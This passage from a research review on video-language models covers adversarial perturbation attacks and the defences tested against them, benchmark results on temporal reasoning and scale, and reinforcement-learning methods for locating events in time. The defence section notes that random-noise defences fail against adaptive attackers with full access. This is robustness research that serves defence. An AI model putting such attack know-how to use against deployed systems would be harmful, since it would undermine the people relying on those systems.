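Wang and colleagues rank the models by the average drop in accuracy and three related measures. Video-ChatGPT ranks as the most robust of 16 models, although it answered 1% of questions correctly with or without the attack. It ranked first because its precision, one of the other measures, rose under attack. On a separate multiple-choice test in the same benchmark it scored 1.3%, far below what guessing would give, probably because the scoring couldn't match its replies to the answer options.

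Ranking models by the number of accuracy points they lose favours weak models, which have fewer points to lose. In the published ranking, GPT-4o comes thirteenth, behind LongVA and TPO, because it lost 5 points and they lost 3 each. But GPT-4o lost a smaller share of its correct answers than either, and on the altered videos it was right nearly twice as often as LongVA. With 100 videos, the difference between losing 3 points and losing 5 is only two answers.

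The same objection applies to the noise task, in which Oryx1.5-7B and ShareGPT4Video-8B seemed much more robust than GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suggest that smaller or simpler models may be less sensitive to noise, but models that get less from the video to begin with would also lose less accuracy. Comparing accuracy on the altered videos with accuracy without video would be more informative than the drop, because it would show whether the models still got anything from the altered videos.

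Some models had larger losses on the description task, which supports the claim that the perturbations harm performance. ShareGPT4Video-8B fell from 43% to 24% and LLaVA-Video-7B from 66% to 49%. VideoLLaMA3-7B stayed at 66% despite losing 5 points on classification, so a model's robustness on one task does not reliably predict its robustness on another.

### Defences

Jiang and colleagues noted in 2025 that work on defences has lagged behind work on attacks, and the most careful recent study of defences covers models for still images. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, which combines CLIP's vision encoder with a language model. They had full access to the model and used a perturbation limit of 8/255, half the limit in the video attacks above.

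The main approach replaces the vision encoder with one trained on perturbed images. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of questions about images. The moderate attack computes the perturbation from one correct answer, while the strong attack uses several and tries again on images where the first attempt failed.

| Vision encoder | No attack | Moderate attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
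| Standard CLIP | 54.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| CLIP, later adapted to resist attacks (FARE) | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Trained on perturbed images and captions at large scale | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| The same, with the rest of the model also trained on perturbed images | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

The best version kept 30.2% under the strong attack but lost about 5 points on ordinary images. FARE gains less because it keeps the encoder's output close to the original CLIP's so that the encoder fits into existing models. Malik and colleagues argue that this constraint limits how robust the encoder can become, so they instead trained the projector and language model to work with the new encoder.

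The order of the training steps mattered. Training the rest of the model on perturbed images while keeping the standard CLIP encoder lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 54.5% to 36.5% and left accuracy under the strong attack at zero. If the encoder's output collapses under a tiny change, the language model has nothing reliable to learn from. Continuing to train the robust encoder at that stage also made the model weaker against strong attacks.

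Another defence, which needs much less computation, is to add random noise to the image just before the model receives it. The noise disrupts the precise pattern that an optimised perturbation depends on. Malik and colleagues measured the similarity between the encoder's outputs for an attacked image and the original, where 1 means identical in direction. Adding noise raised the similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. This raised the standard model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on ordinary images. The defence worked even when attackers knew about the noise and averaged over many random versions of it, but it failed against attackers who had full access and adapted to the whole defence. The researchers therefore recommend it only where outsiders can't see how the system processes its input. Adding a warning to the prompt that the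 image might have been tampered with helped very little.

It is uncertain whether such methods would protect video-language models. In *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five video models with eleven defences that clean up the sampled frames, and found limited, inconsistent protection. This was true even of a defence designed for video, because it relies on continuity between frames, which sparse sampling removes. The attacks exploited what sampling and compression discard rather than small pixel changes, so the study doesn't directly test the defences against an attack like CAVALRY-V.

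Adding noise may also reduce performance more in video models than it did in LLaVA. In the Trust-VideoLLMs noise task, which involved no attack, GPT-4o lost 26 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 42. The type and amount of noise differed from those in the image study, so these results don't predict how much a noise defense would reduce performance, but a developer would need to measure its effect on ordinary videos before using it.

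## Do larger and newer models fail less?

Newer models fail less on several tests of timing and order, with large gains since 2024. Larger models of the same generation are much better at recognising what is in the picture, but only slightly better, if at all, at locating events in time or following their order. Extra frames help when the usual sampling misses the event, but the benefit often stops at around five frames per second.

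Papers use "scale" to mean more parameters, more input frames or a newer model generation. Models of different sizes in one family, such as the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL, share most of their design and training, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of parameter count. Giving one model more frames changes only the input. A new generation changes the training data, the training method and often how the model receives timing information, so its gains can rarely be traced to a single cause.

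### More parameters

Sethuraman and colleagues ran three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on REVEAL, their set of tests in which a shortcut and the video give different answers.

| REVEAL test | 7B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial anomalies | 19.3% | 28.1% | 56.2% |
| Temporal anomalies | 2.9% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Rejecting a false claim | 29.9% | 32.9% | 38.6% |
| Naming a camera motion | 15.3% | 16.0% | 18.0% |

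The largest model detected spatial anomalies, such as an inserted object, almost three times as often as the smallest model, but it detected temporal anomalies, such as shuffled frames, at the same rate. The temporal scores were near 3% and could hide some improvement, because the models had to describe the anomaly in their own words. In a multiple-choice task about videos with one action cut out, the 72B model scored 40% and the 7B model 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. But that task had only 100 videos, so the difference could be due to chance.

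Resistance to false claims rose steadily with size, although a larger model that simply disagreed more often would also score higher.

Wang and colleagues' evidence test shows a similar difference between spatial and temporal results on ordinary videos. The table gives the share of questions on which each model picked the right answer, supporting segment and supporting object.

| Model | Answer | Segment | Object |
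|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 71.4% | 45.7% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.7% | 27.1% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 79.0% | 45.4% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.4% | 63.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.8% | 70.3% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.6% | 71.0% | 86.9% |

From 3B to 72B, Qwen2.5-VL gained 8 points at answering questions and 45 at finding the object, but it found the right segment no more often. The 7B model's segment score dipped close to the 25% expected from guessing, which model size can't explain. The newer Qwen3-VL-4B found the right segment far more often than Qwen2.5-VL-72B, despite having an eighteenth of the parameters. Within Qwen3-VL, the segment score stopped rising at 8B.

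Wang and colleagues also had the models output the times themselves, with similar results. Mean IoU was 21.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 20.5% for the 72B model and 33.0% for Qwen3-VL-4B.

Size helps a little on questions designed to depend on timing. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 600 pairs of short videos that show the same people and objects and differ only in how events unfold. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in one video and holds it still in the other. Each pair comes with two questions whose correct answers differ between the videos, and a model passes only if it gets all four answers right. Random guessing would pass 6.3% of pairs, and people passed 98.2%. Qwen3-VL passed 19.7% at 8B parameters, 22.5% at 30B and 25.8% at 235B. The 6.1-point gain is probably real, but Molmo2-8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, passed 31.2%.

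Total parameter counts are also a poor guide to how much of a model is at work. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network for each token. Qwen3-VL-235B activates 22 billion parameters at a time, and the 30B version activates 3 billion, fewer than the ordinary 8B model. The brief-event benchmark Moment-Video has a long series of sizes for one family, all tested at one frame per second:

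| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 9 billion | 18.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 24.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 10 billion | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 22.8% |

The 27B model did at least as well as one with 15 times as many total parameters. Differences of less than about 4 points could be due to chance, so the table supports only a slow rise in scores with model size. InternVL3.5 barely improved with size in the same test, scoring 14.3% at 4B and 15.7% at 241B.

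Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, measured how much the video contributes by replacing it with a black screen. On 600 VideoMME questions, the video raised accuracy by 21.0 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 29.7 for the 7B version. The larger models are hard to compare because Lee ran most of those above 26B with parameters compressed to 4 bits. One of them, InternVL2-76B, scored 30.8% with the video, compared with 51.3% for the 2B version, which suggests that compression damaged it.

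Lee also compared ordered frames with shuffled ones. Order added 7.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and less than 6 for every other model. Lee concludes that no current architecture uses temporal order at the sampling rate tested, one frame every four seconds. That conclusion is too strong, because Feng and colleagues found that order mattered for only 13.7% of VideoMME questions, so even a model that used order perfectly might gain little more than that.

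### More frames

Li and colleagues tested four models on TimeBlind at three frame rates. The clips average 8.5 seconds, so one frame per second gives a model only eight or nine frames.

| Frames per second | Qwen3-VL-235B | Molmo2-8B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.8% | 31.2% | 46.3% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 35.0% | 31.7% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| 10 | 26.5% | 29.2% | 49.3% | 49.7% |

Going from one to five frames per second raised Qwen3-VL-235B's score by 9.2 points, more than the gain from increasing model size from 8B to 235B. All four models then did worse at ten frames per second. One possible reason is that near-identical frames add tokens without adding much information, but the experiment doesn't test this.

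In frame-rate tests on Moment-Video by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 26.9% at one frame per second to 37.0% at eight, then fell to 34.9% at sixteen. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score peaked at five frames per second. Qwen3.5-27B's score rose only from 24.1% to 25.7% over the whole range. The Qwen models could receive at most 128 frames at the higher rates, so they never received clips longer than eight seconds at the full sixteen frames per second.

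Choosing frames more carefully didn't help on these videos. Liu and colleagues tried two methods that use CLIP to select 64 relevant frames, and neither changed the accuracy of three open models by more than 1 point. Evenly spaced frames already captured 582 of the 609 annotated events, which left little room for improvement, and one of the selection methods captured only 567. Selection helped much more in Seo and Kim's study because a nine-second event in an hour-long video is easy to miss.

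Lee also varied the frame rate, from 0.5 to 24 frames per second, and found that the video's contribution stayed flat on VideoMME's temporal reasoning questions. But there were only 100 such questions. If 30% of answers differ with and without the video, the margin of error is about 11 points, so Lee could have missed a gain as large as Gemini's on Moment-Video.

Extra frames help more often on long videos. In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 30 benchmarks whose videos average at least five minutes. On 18 of them, more frames raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score by at least 5 points, and on 9 the score was still rising at 600 frames. In a separate test on a wider set of benchmarks, they gave Qwen3-VL-8B either sharper frames or more of them. Sharper frames helped more on 11 benchmarks and extra frames on 3, with little difference on the rest.

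The effect of a higher frame rate also depends on the type of question. In *SAW-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial awareness, Gemini 3 Flash scored 53.6% overall at one frame per second and 49.3% at six. Its accuracy at planning a route back rose from 55.9% to 59.8%, while its accuracy at recognising the shape of a route fell from 69.1% to 57.0%.

A high frame rate can be necessary without being enough. *Time Blindness* (2025) tested people and models on videos in which each frame looks like noise and the content emerges only from changes between frames. Three people identified nothing at one frame per second, 59.4% at ten, and over 95% at twenty or more. Every model scored 0% at every rate. These videos are unlike ordinary footage, so the result doesn't predict how often models fail in normal use, but it shows that the tested models lacked an ability that people have.

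### Newer generations

A higher score on a general video benchmark is weak evidence that a new model handles time better. Song and colleagues audited 115 benchmarks and found 35 on which a method that never saw the video scored within 5 points of the result with video. On 51 benchmarks where simpler shortcuts did not work, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled. The share of benchmarks that needed no video rose from 19% among those released up to 2024 to 34% among those from 2025 and 2026.

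Tests built to require order are more informative, and scores on them have risen a lot. On TVBench, the best model of 2024 in the original tests, Tarsier-34B, scored 55.5%, compared with 94.8% for people. The overview of ByteDance's *Seed2.0* models gives newer scores on TVBench and TOMATO:

| Model | TVBench | TOMATO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.1% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.6% | 60.8% |
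| Seed2.0 Mini (February 2026) | 70.5% | 47.4% |
| Seed2.0 Lite (February 2026) | 71.5% | 57.3% |
| Seed2.0 Pro (February 2026) | 75.0% | 59.9% |
| Seed2.0 Lite (April 2026) | 80.4% | 72.5% |

In the February release of Seed2.0, the larger models did better. Ten weeks later, an update put the middle-sized model, Seed2.0 Lite, 12.6 points ahead of the largest on TOMATO and 5.4 points ahead on TVBench. When TOMATO first appeared, people beat the best model by 57.3 points. Seed2.0 Lite is now 27.5 points short of a perfect score, so that gap has at least halved.

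TimeBlind gives direct evidence that a recent commercial model uses frame order. GPT-5 answered 77.3% of individual questions correctly with ordered frames and 49.6% with shuffled frames, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the model still passed fewer than half of the pairs. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did worst on pairs testing how an event unfolds, such as its speed or force, passing 32.4% and 37.3% of them, respectively.

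*OmniCompass* (2026), a benchmark published in October, tests the newest models. It reports several scores for each task, so the table gives the lowest and highest.

| Model | Frames | Temporal grounding | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 21.3 to 27.5 | 62.7 to 70.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 22.2 to 30.5 | 62.4 to 69.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 26.3 to 31.7 | 59.4 to 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64 | 19.3 to 26.6 | 65.7 to 73.6 |
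| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64 | 27.1 to 33.8 | 69.1 to 76.6 |

Each newer GPT model in the table did better than the one before on every temporal grounding score, although question answering didn't improve overall. But ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro scored below the older Seed 2.0 Pro on all the temporal grounding measures.

Results for the Qwen models are also mixed. Qwen3-VL located evidence much better than Qwen2.5-VL, but on REVEAL's temporal anomalies Qwen3-VL-235B scored 3.1%, about the same as Qwen2.5-VL-72B. On Moment-Video, Qwen3.5-9B outscored Qwen3-VL-8B, 18.6% to 14.0%, but the later Qwen3.6-27B scored 22.5%, no better than Qwen3.5-27B.

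Lee even found that the newer model gained less from the video, with 10.7 points for Qwen3-VL-8B compared with 29.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This conflicts with the Evidence-Backed results, where Qwen3-VL was better at both answering and locating evidence. The sparse sampling in Lee's study may have disadvantaged the newer model.

Some older benchmarks lack scores for recent frontier models. On Vinoground, the reference point is still GPT-4o's 35.0% from 2024, compared with 90.0% for people. ByteDance's comparison covers 30 video benchmarks but omits Vinoground and TemporalBench, a 2024 test of fine-grained actions. It also has no GPT or Claude scores on TVBench or TOMATO. The latest Claude model tested on TimeBlind, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 13.6% of pairs, fewer than Qwen3-VL-8B.

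### Closed models and undisclosed sizes

The best commercial models usually beat the best open ones on these tests, but this is little evidence about the effect of size, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish parameter counts for these models. Li and colleagues list all of the counts as "unknown".

Sethuraman and colleagues conclude that scale is not the main remedy because their largest model was not the best on any test. The largest model of known size was Qwen3-VL-235B, and the models that placed first were Gemini models. If Gemini 2.5 Pro has more parameters than Qwen3-VL-235B, the same results would suggest that scale helps. Among the open models, Qwen3-VL-235B was the best at naming camera motions, rejecting false claims and detecting spatial anomalies. The flat temporal scores within the Qwen2.5-VL family support their conclusion better.

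Open and closed models differ in training and in whether they reason before answering. On a random 30% of TimeBlind, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B passed 27.8% of pairs, compared with 19.4% for the standard version and 25.6% for the standard 235B model. The sample had only about 180 pairs, so none of these gaps is certain, but reasoning may matter as much as a thirtyfold increase in parameters. Reasoning could therefore explain part of any gap between GPT-5 and a standard open model.

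The input often differs between models too. On REVEAL's fragmented videos, for example, Gemini received far more frames than the open models. Liu and colleagues found that the ranking of the three Seed models on Moment-Video changed when all three received the same frames.

Song and colleagues removed that difference by giving every model the same fixed input on the 840 questions in Video-Index. Claude Opus 5 beat every open model by more than 37 points. But they had built the test by removing questions that small Qwen3-VL models could answer from partial information or from 32 frames. This filtering probably widened the gap, at least for the Qwen models, because it would have removed many questions that models with similar strengths and weaknesses could answer.

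## Which changes to training reduce the failures?

Two kinds of training clearly help. Training on the exact times of events makes models much better at moment localisation, and training on clips whose labels depend on frame order makes them use frame order in other videos. Both work on models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, sometimes with only a few thousand examples. But better localisation has hardly improved the models' answers, and models trained for it often name a time even when the video is completely black.

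### Reinforcement learning with overlap as the reward

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the text of the correct answer, gives almost no credit for a time that is nearly right.

Reinforcement learning scores whole answers instead. Most of the studies here use an algorithm called GRPO:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, typically eight.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, such as its IoU with the true interval. Researchers call this a verifiable reward because no person has to judge the answer.
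3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the answers with positive results more probable and those with negative results less probable.

The woman pats the animal from second 10 to second 20. The three predictions of 12 to 32, 14 to 18 and 11 to 23 seconds have IoUs of 0.36, 0.40 and 0.69. Step 3 turns these into −0.83, −0.58 and +1.41, so training favours the third prediction, although its boundaries are not exact.

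Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Time-R1*, applied this method to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their reward multiplies the IoU by a penalty for each misplaced boundary:

IoU × (1 − |s − s′| / t) × (1 − |e − e′| / t),

where s and e are the predicted start and end, s′ and e′ are the true ones, and t is the length of the video. If the event fills a 30-second video and the model answers "10 to 25 seconds", the IoU is 0.5 but the reward is 0.28. The model earns one more point for writing out its reasoning before the answer in a fixed format.

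The researchers started with 339,000 labelled examples and kept 2,500 of moderate difficulty, since a model learns little from examples it already solves and nothing from those where every attempt scores zero. They trained on these for five passes, dropping examples once the model solved them. The resulting model reached an R@0.5 of 60.8% on Charades-STA, which was not in its training data. The original model scored 53.6% in Huang and colleagues' test with its own video pipeline.

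The choice and repetition of examples mattered more than the reward formula. On the researchers' own 800-query test, training with plain IoU as the reward gave an R@0.5 of 24.8%, the modified reward alone gave 23.6%, and the full recipe gave 29.4%.

Reinforcement learning also transferred better than supervised training on the same small dataset. On ActivityNet Captions, it raised mean IoU from 16.3% to 29.2%. Supervised training of the whole language model lowered mean IoU to 15.4%, while supervised training of only a small set of added weights raised it to 25.9%.

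Part of a high score on Charades-STA comes from matching its labelling habits. *Accuracy Is Not Evidence* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 870 questions with both the original labels and newer ones made for *TimeLens*. Time-R1 and two similar models beat the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the old labels but only matched it on the new ones. TimeLens-8B, trained on labels of the newer kind, did the reverse. Much of the difference is in how long the labelled events are. Setting all of TimeLens-8B's predictions to eight seconds, with their midpoints unchanged, raised its R@0.5 on the original labels from 41.7% to 67.8%.

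### Better labels and a reward for near misses

Plain IoU has a gap as a reward: it is zero for every interval that misses the event, however narrowly. If all eight answers miss, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TimeLens2*, added a second reward based on the Wasserstein distance. Imagine the true interval and the predicted one as equal amounts of sand, each spread evenly over its own stretch of time. The distance W is how far the sand has to move, on average, to turn one into the other. The reward is

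exp(−W / L),

where L is the length of the event. For an event from second 10 to second 20, the answer "22 to 32" has a W of 12 and earns 0.30, while "70 to 80" has a W of 60 and earns 0.002. Their IoUs are both zero. The same formula works for events that occur several times in a video.

The researchers also built a large training set, TimeLens2-93K, mostly automatically. One model captions each part of a video, and another writes a query from the captions. Two other models then locate the event independently, and the query is kept only if their intervals overlap with an IoU above 0.9. A text-video similarity check removes mismatched queries, and a larger model adjusts the boundaries.

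The table shows how Qwen3-VL-4B improved over the stages of training, as the average of its mean IoU on seven benchmarks.

| Training | Average mean IoU |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 34.7% |
| Supervised, 5% of the new data (4,700 examples) | 42.8% |
| Supervised, all the new data (93,200 examples) | 45.8% |
| Supervised, with two other datasets added | 46.4% |
| Then reinforcement learning, IoU reward | 47.0% |
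| Then reinforcement learning, IoU and distance rewards | 47.7% |

Supervised training produced 11.7 of the 13 points, and the first 4,700 examples alone produced 8.1. The new distance reward reduced the share of groups in which every answer got the same reward from 13.8% to 3.6%, as intended, but added only 0.7 points. Two thirds of the 4,332 predictions that still missed the event completely were more than five event lengths away. The distance reward made only 5.7% of these overlap the event, compared with 21.9% of those within one event length. This agrees with Seo and Kim's finding that the main difficulty in long videos is locating the right region.

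Training on fewer but cleaner labels gave better results. The 735,400 unfiltered labels from one of the locating models gave an average of 42.0%, while the 93,200 filtered and corrected ones gave 45.8%.

Training also improved localisation more than size did. The 2-billion-parameter version of TimeLens2 averages 44.5%, compared with 40.2% for Qwen3.5-397B. Some of that lead may again reflect shared labelling habits, because three of the seven benchmarks use the TimeLens labels and TimeLens-8B helped to label the training data. Shared habits probably don't explain the 4B model's rise from 20.3% to 48.1% on the long-video benchmark VUE-TR-V2. On first-person videos, the 4B model reached only 18.6%.

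### Results from autumn 2026

*Beyond Scalar IoU* (Cho, Jhoo and Kim, 2026) changes how GRPO assigns credit by giving more reward for covering the parts of an event that few of the eight sampled answers cover. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the base model, this method reached an R@0.5 of 65.1% on Charades-STA and 47.1% on ActivityNet Captions, compared with 60.8% and 39.0% for Time-R1.

Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FinishStrong*, found that models locate the ends of events less accurately than the starts. Even in strong commercial models, the average error is 39% to 65% larger for the end. Errors in locating the start also make the predicted end less accurate. When the researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B the true start, its average error at the end fell from 11.2 to 7.4 seconds.

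Ordinary GRPO does little to correct this, because it gives one reward to the whole interval. Suppose an event lasts from second 20 to second 40 and the model has already written "32" as the start. The highest IoU it can still reach is 0.4, by ending at 40. If the other answers in the group average 0.6, training makes that correct ending less likely. Zou and colleagues instead sample four starts with three endings each, and compare each ending only with the others that follow the same start. During the supervised stage, they also train the model to predict endings after its own starts rather than after correct ones.

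The 9-billion-parameter model trained from Qwen3.5-9B reached a mean IoU of 61.7% on the re-annotated TimeLens benchmark, 9.5 points above its base model and level with Gemini 3.8 Flash at 61.6%. Time-R1 scores 37.0% on the same benchmark. As with TimeLens2, the supervised stage produced most of the gain, about 6 points.

### Whether better localisation improves answers

Large gains in localisation have brought small gains in answer accuracy. Time-R1 scored 54.2% on long-video questions from VideoMME, up from 53.0% for its base model. *VideoTemp-o3* (2026) isolated the effect more directly by adding localisation examples to supervised training, which raised mean IoU on the ReXTime benchmark by 16.5 points and answer accuracy by 1.1 points. Many VideoQA questions can be answered without the relevant segment, which limits how much better localisation can improve accuracy.

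Locating evidence and answering correctly can also conflict when a model is trained for both at once. To avoid this, *Think with Grounding* (2026) rewards the model for locating evidence only if its final answer is correct. *TimeThink* (2026) rewards the times that a model cites in its reasoning, which improved localisation on Charades-STA by 5.0% over standard GRPO.

A separate matter is whether training makes a model's intervals depend more on the event itself. Jin and colleagues measured this with a control borrowed from the logic of drug trials. For each question, they compute the log-probability that a model gives to the annotated interval, averaged over the tokens of the answer. They then black out the frames of the event, and separately black out the same number of frames elsewhere in the video, as a placebo. If d_E and d_O are the drops in log-probability after the two edits, the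 difference

ψ = d_E − d_O

is large for a model that relies on the event and zero for one that reacts equally to any missing frames. The researchers report how much training changes ψ on questions that the model gets right both before and after. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can differ by up to 0.23, so smaller changes don't count as an effect.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Change in R@0.5 (points) | Change in ψ |
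|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 2,400 examples | +9.4 | −0.09 |
| Time-R1 | +12.2 | +0.02 |
| TimeZero | +19.8 | −0.08 |
| VideoChat-R1 | +20.1 | +0.05 |
| Placebo-controlled training | +4.4 | +1.63 |
| Reinforcement learning with the placebo-controlled objective added | about +16 | about +0.9 |

The three named models use IoU-based rewards. None of them depends on the event more than the original model does, but the original already depended on it heavily. Its accuracy was 69% lower when the event was blacked out than when other frames were. The three models' new answers also come partly from the video. When the researchers moved the event elsewhere in the video, these models' predictions followed it 15 to 21 points more often than the original model's did.

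Answering without evidence is a clearer fault. When every frame was black, the original model gave a time interval for 12% of the questions, and the model with supervised training did so for 78%. With Time-R1's prompt, Time-R1 did so for 80% and TimeZero for 97%. These models would probably also give a confident time for an event that isn't in the video.

The researchers then turned the measurement into a training objective. Let r(v) be how much training has raised the log-probability of the correct interval, given video v. With v_E for the video without the event and v_O for the placebo version, the main terms of the loss are

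−log σ(β[r(v) − r(v_E)]) − log σ(β[r(v_O) − r(v_E)]).

The first term trains the model to lose confidence when the event disappears, and the second trains it to lose more confidence then than after the placebo edit. A third term penalises the model if its reaction to the placebo grows well beyond the original model's. Without the second and third terms, the model learned to lose confidence after any edit. Liang and colleagues' remedy carries the same risk because it compares the intact video only with a damaged one.

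After this training, blacking out the event cut the model's R@0.5 from 52.3% to 8.7%, while blacking out other frames left it unchanged. Used alone, the objective improves accuracy less than supervised training, but combined with reinforcement learning, it keeps the full gain. However, both the combined model and the model trained by reinforcement learning alone are less likely than the original model to decline queries that belong to a different video.

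### Reinforcement learning on synthetic clips

Models can improve at localisation without using frame order, so training for order needs its own test. Avyay Sadhu and Patrick Cooper ran one in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (October 2026). They used GRPO to train four open models on questions about CLEVRER, a set of computer-generated clips of colliding objects, rewarding them for choosing the correct option. One version of Qwen3-VL-8B also trained on real questions from NExT-QA.

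The models were tested on 105 CLEVRER questions about what would have happened if something had been different, and on roughly 300 questions from each of two real-video datasets. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Test | Original | After synthetic clips | After synthetic clips and real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER, frames in order | 37.1% | 41.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVRER, frames shuffled | 40.0% | 42.9% | 48.6% |
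| CLEVRER, no frames | 17.1% | 27.6% | 23.8% |
| NExT-QA, temporal questions | 70.7% | 44.0% | 69.7% |
| MVBench, nine tasks | 62.1% | 36.9% | 59.8% |

Training on synthetic clips raised accuracy by 4.8 points with frames and by 10.5 points without them. The gain with frames is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from −5.6 to 15.1). The gain without frames may only mean that the models learned to pick a letter instead of declining to answer, which is a simpler explanation than learning to answer from the text and fits the results better. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and without frames all four models started below that, at 4.8% to 18.1%, and ended close to it, at 23.8% to 31.4%. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy with frames also started far below guessing, rising from 7.6% to 30.5%.

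The losses on real video were 26.7 and 25.2 points. On one MVBench task about the order in which characters appear, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 11.8%. Adding real questions to the training recovered most of the lost points. The other three models fared better after training on synthetic clips alone. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 4.3 points on NExT-QA, and Qwen3-VL-4B improved on both datasets.

A flaw in the labels may have contributed. When a CLEVRER question had several correct options, the software kept only the last as the answer, so a model that chose another correct option got no credit. In the researchers' original test set of 300 questions, 195 had more than one correct option, and the kept answer was D in 52% of cases. Training on such labels could teach a model to prefer later letters. The saved records don't include the letters the models chose, so nobody can check whether this happened.

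The tests showed little sign that training helped models use frame order, although they were too small to rule out an advantage of a few points. The one clear change was in Qwen3-VL-4B, which did slightly worse with ordered frames before training on synthetic clips and 12.4 points better with them afterward.

In a second experiment, with corrected questions and three runs per method, the researchers compared GRPO with supervised training on the same data. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 60.7% on CLEVRER before training, 71.3% after supervised training and 67.4% after GRPO. GRPO also did worse on real video, but almost entirely because the scoring program couldn't parse about a tenth of its NExT-QA replies. In the Time-R1 results, by contrast, reinforcement learning transferred better. The difference in tasks may explain this, because an overlap reward gives partial credit for a nearly correct time, which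 isn't possible with a multiple-choice answer.

### Labels that need frame order

The training data in that study didn't ensure that a model needed frame order to earn the reward. ORDO, a method Luan and colleagues published in November 2026, builds this requirement into the data.

Suppose a car appears at positions 0, 1, 4 and 9 in four frames taken at equal intervals. The gaps grow, so the car is speeding up. If the clip is played backwards, the car appears at 9, 4, 1 and 0, so it is slowing down. The two clips contain the same four frames but have opposite labels, so a model can tell them apart only by the order of the frames.

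Including some clips of this kind is not enough, because the rest of the dataset can still leak the answer. If cars always moved to the right, a car that sped up would appear at 0, 1, 4 and 9, and one that slowed down would appear at 0, 5, 8 and 9. A model could then learn that "bunched on the left" means speeding up, without using the order. The criterion therefore applies to the whole dataset. Let M(V) be the frames of clip V as an unordered collection. For two labels c and c′ and any question q, the data must satisfy

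P(M(V) | q, c) = P(M(V) | q, c′).

In words, any pile of frames is equally likely under both labels. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the two labels after seeing the pile are

P(c | M, q) / P(c′ | M, q) = [P(M | q, c) / P(M | q, c′)] × [P(c | q) / P(c′ | q)].

The criterion makes the first factor on the right equal to 1, so seeing the frames without their order doesn't change the odds. A model that sees only unordered frames therefore can't beat always choosing the more common label. Randomly shuffled frames carry no more information than unordered ones, so a model trained on shuffled clips can't learn to separate these labels. Its score shows how much of a gain comes from other effects, such as getting used to the question format.

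Luan and colleagues generated 4,000 clips of moving objects that cover changes of speed, direction, back-and-forth movement, counting, which of two objects starts first, and how many objects move. A clip and its reverse contain the same frames, so the frames reveal nothing about the label unless their order is known. Some labels, such as constant speed, have no reversed partner, so the researchers matched the start, end and path of the movement instead. The positions still reveal a little about these labels, because a car moving at constant speed through 0, 3, 6 and 9 is spaced differently from one that speeds up or slows down. In every counting clip, the object covers the same stretch at an even pace, so its positions reveal almost nothing about the number of repetitions.

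The training leaves the vision encoder unchanged and adjusts the language model with a small set of added weights. Each step also includes real videos on which the model must keep its original answer probabilities, to avoid a collapse on real video like Qwen3-VL-8B's in the October study. Without this safeguard, accuracy on the MotionBench benchmark fell by 8.8 points.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, on TOMATO, TVBench, MotionBench and TempCompass.

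| Model | Trained on shuffled clips, average of four | ORDO, average of four | ORDO, TOMATO alone | ORDO, average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.8 | +7.6 | +21.7 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | +0.6 | +7.0 | +19.4 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.8 | +4.9 | +13.8 | +2.0 |
| Molmo2-8B | +0.2 | +5.1 | +17.3 | +1.1 |

Most of the average gain comes from TOMATO, and all four models got slightly worse on MotionBench. Training Qwen3.5-9B on random answers instead of the correct ones lowered its average by 5.3 points, so exposure to the clips doesn't explain the improvement.

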